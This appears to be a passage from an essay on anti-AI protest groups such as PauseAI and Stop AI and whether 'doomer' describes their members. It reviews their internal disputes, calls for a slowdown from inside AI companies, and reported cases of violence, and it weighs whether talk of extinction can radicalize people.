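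The director of PauseAI's British branch writes in *One year of PauseAI UK* that the march was a great success for cooperation, but that the group concentrates on human-level and superhuman AI rather than present harms. He considers worries about jobs and killer robots important in themselves and "a good stepping stone" towards concern about the risk of extinction. He is also glad that the name PauseAI commits the group to its demand, because organizers are often tempted to water it down. Pull the Plug has kept its own emphasis too. Its page for its December march, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright and environmental damage, but not extinction.

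### Worries about looking extreme

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from people who share the protesters' fears. One critic warned that blockades would make activists look like a "doomsayer caricature", but didn't think a coalition would help either, because it might end up campaigning against image generators, which have little to do with extinction, or for rules that strengthen the biggest companies. Another critic accused PauseAI of juvenile stunts and said its members had called Altman and Amodei evil. When asked for evidence, the critic found a video of members calling Amodei and Hassabis "reckless", and admitted to having probably misremembered. A defender replied that "reckless" was tame for a protest chant.

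Elmore has answered such critics by saying that AI safety insiders care more about their reputation in technology circles than about reducing the risk, according to the notes to Doom Debates' *These Effective Altruists Betrayed Me* (2025). This may be true of some of them, but people can also stay away from a protest because they think it will backfire.

PauseAI says that its protests are peaceful and that there is no evidence that protests backfire unless they are violent. Even if that is right, a harmless protest can still fail to persuade anyone. The British branch tries to avoid the caricature through its style. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the director describes a more measured tone than most campaigns use, positive imagery and many members who had never been activists. After people at the London march chanted "Techbros, back in the basement", members argued at length in the group's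 chat about whether "techbro" was a useful word. One participant thought those against it had won.

*You should come to the AI protest*, an invitation to the San Francisco march of July 2026, warns readers from the AI safety community that some of the crowd will be radical, with people shouting "Quit Your Job" and speeches they won't agree with. It urges them to come anyway, because "if you stay home to avoid the noise, the noise is all that's left". A commenter who had been to PauseAI's British protests wrote that they had shared these worries, including about being "the kind of person that goes to protests". They found some of the talking points too simple, but also met thoughtful people and had detailed conversations with passers-by.

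## Whether the label fits, and whether it matters

Some people who march against AI companies are doomers in the stronger sense, because they expect human extinction, though they are trying to prevent it. Others barely fit the mildest sense of the word. The protesters who take the most drastic action are not always the most pessimistic.

### Individual marchers

The marcher who found the London demonstration of February 2026 too generically left-wing fits the stronger sense of "doomer" well. The marcher would not be shocked if companies built superintelligence within five years, would be surprised if it took fifty, and believes that everyone will die once they build it. Otherwise, the marcher is "pretty bullish on AI progress", dismisses complaints about water use, takes deepfakes and job losses seriously, and expects AI to do more good than harm. "Doomer" fairly describes the forecast, but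 it would mislead anyone who took it to mean despair. The marcher supported a treaty to pause AI despite expecting it to hurt the economy and disliking the government oversight it would require.

Sloan, who joined the San Francisco march in July 2026, is harder to classify. He wants a pause because nobody really understands how these systems work, and their effects on the economy and human psychology are profound and almost impossible to plan for. He would not outlaw language models, and he agrees with others that businesses and researchers could spend decades absorbing the existing ones. He also thinks a pause would prove that people can still make choices about a powerful technology instead of leaving them to the market. He used the word for others in the crowd, joking that he had spotted two of the "doomiest doomers". He may fit the mildest sense of the label, since he doesn't rule out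 extinction, but his case for a pause doesn't depend on that possibility.

Stop AI's founders fit the label best. In a podcast interview in October 2024, Kirchner said that the group's members didn't care about their criminal records if they were "going to be dead here pretty soon". He was explaining why he was willing to go to jail to stop AI, though the remark sounds fatalistic on its own. He told another interviewer that the group's motivation was "preventing our loved ones, and all of humanity, from dying".

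Wynd Kaufmyn, a member of Stop AI's leadership council, met the group's founders at a protest in support of Palestine. She told UnHerd (Morgan, 2026) that the trouble with AI comes from "corporations running the world". She worries about extinction, but also about surveillance, autonomous weapons and lost jobs, and she doesn't want the group's message "to be all doom". In August 2026 she went to jail for locking OpenAI's doors. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) called her the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest, although Reichstadter had spent time in San Francisco County Jail the previous December for allegedly defying a court order to stay away from OpenAI.

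"Doomer" describes the London marcher who carried a placard better than it describes Kaufmyn, even though Kaufmyn broke the law. It doesn't describe the picture-book illustrators on the same march, who had come about copyright. Nobody can say how many marchers the word fits without a survey of their beliefs.

### Disagreements among the people called doomers

PauseAI and PauseAI US show how much the word "doomer" can hide. They have almost the same name and ask for the same thing. Elmore's American group says on its fundraising page, *PauseAI US*, that it can do good even without the international treaty it wants, mainly by making more moderate safety measures politically acceptable. PauseAI had listed the American group among the national organizations in its network.

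By 2026 PauseAI and PauseAI US had fallen out. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes of PauseAI warned readers that PauseAI US was "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach". PauseAI then told supporters by email that it "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". It said in the email that, as part of its commitment to nonviolence, campaigners should condemn harmful actions but never attack people's character.

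Elmore thinks it is wrong to work for AI companies or to defend them, and that there is no polite way to tell people so. She thinks polite criticism is too easy to ignore, while an angry confrontation may start to change someone's mind. Her critics pointed to an essay in which she imagined AI developers answering for a disaster and compared their likely legal defense to one that defendants tried at Nuremberg. One critic took this as a call for state violence. A defender replied that courts exist so that people don't have to resort to violence.

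Yudkowsky thought PauseAI had legitimate reasons to cut ties, although he did not endorse everything in the email. Other people who fear AI found the ban on judging character absurd, since they saw what people do as the best evidence of their character. A journalist could call almost everyone in this argument a doomer, and readers would learn nothing about what divided them. The confusion also had a practical effect on one person, who hesitated to join PauseAI's British branch because they believed it endorsed Elmore's approach.

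Stop AI differs from both groups in its demands and funding. It once proposed a permanent ban on artificial neural networks above a computing limit of 10²⁵ operations, with life in prison for anyone who broke it. Weiss-Blatt, whose research Sacks used for his "Doomer Industrial Complex", pointed out in Techdirt that companies had already trained dozens of models beyond that limit. She also described Stop AI as a loose group of volunteers without the wealthy backers who fund much of the field, so by her account Sacks's phrase doesn't fit it. PauseAI has institutional support, and according to Goldman its largest funder is the Future of Life Institute.

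Stop AI does not treat other people who fear extinction as allies. On X, the group swore at the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 extinction statement, and called Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind LessWrong, a "pro-extinction murderer".

### Calls for a slowdown from inside the companies

In the summer and fall of 2026, people who build AI began asking for something close to what the marchers wanted. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September. According to IBTimes UK's *Three AI Titans, One Terrifying Warning* (2026), Altman and Musk also warned that AI was moving too fast, but President Trump rejected a slowdown.

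Researchers at AI companies were also making forecasts as alarming as those of many protesters. One at Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) described PauseAI's Downing Street demonstrators as taking "scientists' warning" to the government.

In July, Sloan had quoted a post by the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, and thought "the spirit of Stop the AI Race's demand" was clearly visible in it. The institute wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other developers verifiably did the same, once they had systems for checking on each other.

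The positions still differ. The marchers wanted an immediate public promise from every chief executive, whereas the institute described what the company would probably do under conditions that did not yet exist. The employees asked for the means to slow down, which a government could develop and never use. Amodei opposes a general pause, and Stop AI wants a permanent ban.

"Doomer" never cleanly separated the protesters from the companies, because Altman and Hassabis signed the extinction statement in 2023. It became even less useful after September 2026, because some executives then shared part of the protesters' demand as well as their fear. The clearer difference, which "protester" conveys and "doomer" doesn't, is that the executives continue to build frontier AI while the protesters stand outside and ask them to stop.

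### Kirchner's disappearance

The most serious objection to the protesters' message is that it might drive someone to violence. Critics usually cite two cases, and the earlier one began with an argument over how much Stop AI should talk about doom.

In the fall of 2025 the group elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who wanted to talk about more than extinction because "when people get too scared they just kind of shut down". Kirchner, apparently frustrated by the change, stormed out of a planning meeting in November. According to Morgan, Kirchner later came back and asked for access to the group's money, and when he didn't get it he hit Hall several times in the head. Hall says Kirchner told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me".

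Kirchner apologized, but Stop AI expelled him and told the police he might be a danger to AI developers. Members were in touch with him until the evening of 20 November. The next morning, when he was due in court over the blockades of OpenAI, they found his home in West Oakland unlocked and empty. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to the group, said Kirchner had left his laptop and phone behind. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices and told employees to remove their badges when they left and avoid wearing clothes with the company's logo.

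Police said callers had reported that Kirchner was threatening to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people". But Stop AI said it was not aware of any specific threat, and a member of OpenAI's security team told staff there was no sign of anyone carrying out a threat. No attack followed, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026. His expulsion and disappearance are well established, but the claim that he planned to kill anyone rests on other people's reports of what he said.

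### The attack on Altman's home

Daniel Moreno-Gama, from Spring, Texas, is accused of attacking Altman's home in April 2026. The U.S. Attorney's Office alleges in its press release *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that he traveled to San Francisco to kill the head of an AI company. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that, according to the authorities, he had written about the danger AI posed to humanity. Prosecutors say he was carrying a document with the names and addresses of AI executives, and that he told guards at OpenAI he wanted to burn down the building and kill everyone inside.

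He faces federal charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm, and California has charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson. Newsday (2026) reported that he pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, had earlier called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

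The latest detailed account of the case is ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), which covered a hearing on 8 July. A judge set 19 August for the preliminary hearing, which decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial. Ward said that Moreno-Gama was suffering from acute psychosis during the attack. Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, but his lawyers were not seeking that for the time being.

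The suspect's motive is also a legal question. US attorney Craig Missakian told reporters that he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials, according to ABC News (2026). That left open whether the attack legally counted as political, even though prosecutors had already cited the suspect's writing about AI.

Both protest groups condemned the attack and said Moreno-Gama had never been a member. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) disputed online descriptions of him as a "PauseAI activist". He had joined the group's public Discord chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI said none explicitly called for violence, although someone had flagged one as "ambiguous". In December 2025 he wrote there, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He could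 have meant anything from a petition to a firebomb, and the words look more ominous after the attack than they would have at the time.

According to Stop AI, he joined its online forum several months before the attack, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" After someone answered with a firm yes, he stopped posting. The exchange shows that he was already thinking about violence or how to discuss it, and that the group refused to host such talk, but not where he got the idea.

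Others who warn about AI also rejected the attack. Anthony Aguirre, CEO of the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argued that such violence would be immoral even if it worked, and that nothing hurts a cause more.

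### Can talk of extinction radicalize people?

Weiss-Blatt thinks these condemnations are not enough. She accepts that Elmore has never advocated violence, and she tells readers in an endnote to her Techdirt article not to confuse Stop AI with PauseAI. But she argues that both groups, and writers such as Yudkowsky, make extinction sound imminent. Even if nobody tells them to be violent, she thinks, young and anxious followers looking for a purpose may take this literally and conclude that almost anything is justified if it saves everyone.

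She has some evidence from inside the movement. In September 2024, Reichstadter wrote that if people took precautions in proportion to the danger, many AGI developers "would have a bullet put through their head". Kirchner's friends said that the thought of AI harming his sister was consuming him, and Kaufmyn worried that anxiety about a catastrophe had led to his disappearance. In response, Ellen asked fellow activists to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027. So people who share the protesters' fears take the psychological risk seriously.

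It is much less certain that distress leads to violence. Kirchner is missing and has not explained himself, and Moreno-Gama's lawyer blames psychosis, a claim the court has yet to examine. Both men feared AI and had contact with protest groups, but the same is true of thousands of people who have hurt nobody. Two cases cannot show whether warnings of extinction make violence more likely, or whether troubled people sometimes attach themselves to whatever frightens them. Protest groups might even reduce the danger, though nobody has tested that either. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organizing mattered more after the attack because it could "give people something other than violence to do".

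Weiss-Blatt's case also depends on a disputed factual claim. She thinks talk of imminent extinction is misleading as well as dangerous, so she sees no loss in silencing it. People who believe the danger is real can't just stop warning others, but they can avoid false certainty and say clearly that violence wouldn't help. This applies to AI companies as well as protesters. An anxious reader may find a warning from an Anthropic researcher more frightening than a slogan on a placard, because the researcher is harder to dismiss.

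Mauro Lubrano, a University of Bath lecturer who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, objected to treating all these people alike. He told Goldman that groups campaigning for regulation or a pause are clearly distinct from those that want to destroy technology by force, and that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaigners. He also recommended listening to them. The Luddites, English textile workers of the 19th century, turned to violence after others ignored their concerns about machines disrupting their lives. On this view, dismissing protesters as irrational could itself contribute to extremism. The historical comparison makes that plausible, but it doesn't show that dismissal contributed to either of the recent cases.

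Elmore said people were smearing PauseAI US by connecting it to the attack. Moreno-Gama had posted on a global public server separate from PauseAI US's organizing channels, and had never held an official role. Elmore said the group vets volunteers and controls its messaging to distance itself from extreme views. She expected people to see, as they learned more about AI, that "it's not so easy to paint [all of us] with one brush".

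Headline writers were still applying the label to very different people that year. In April, Fortune (2026) called the man accused of trying to kill Altman an "AI doomer", the same term it used in September when covering Coxon's resignation.
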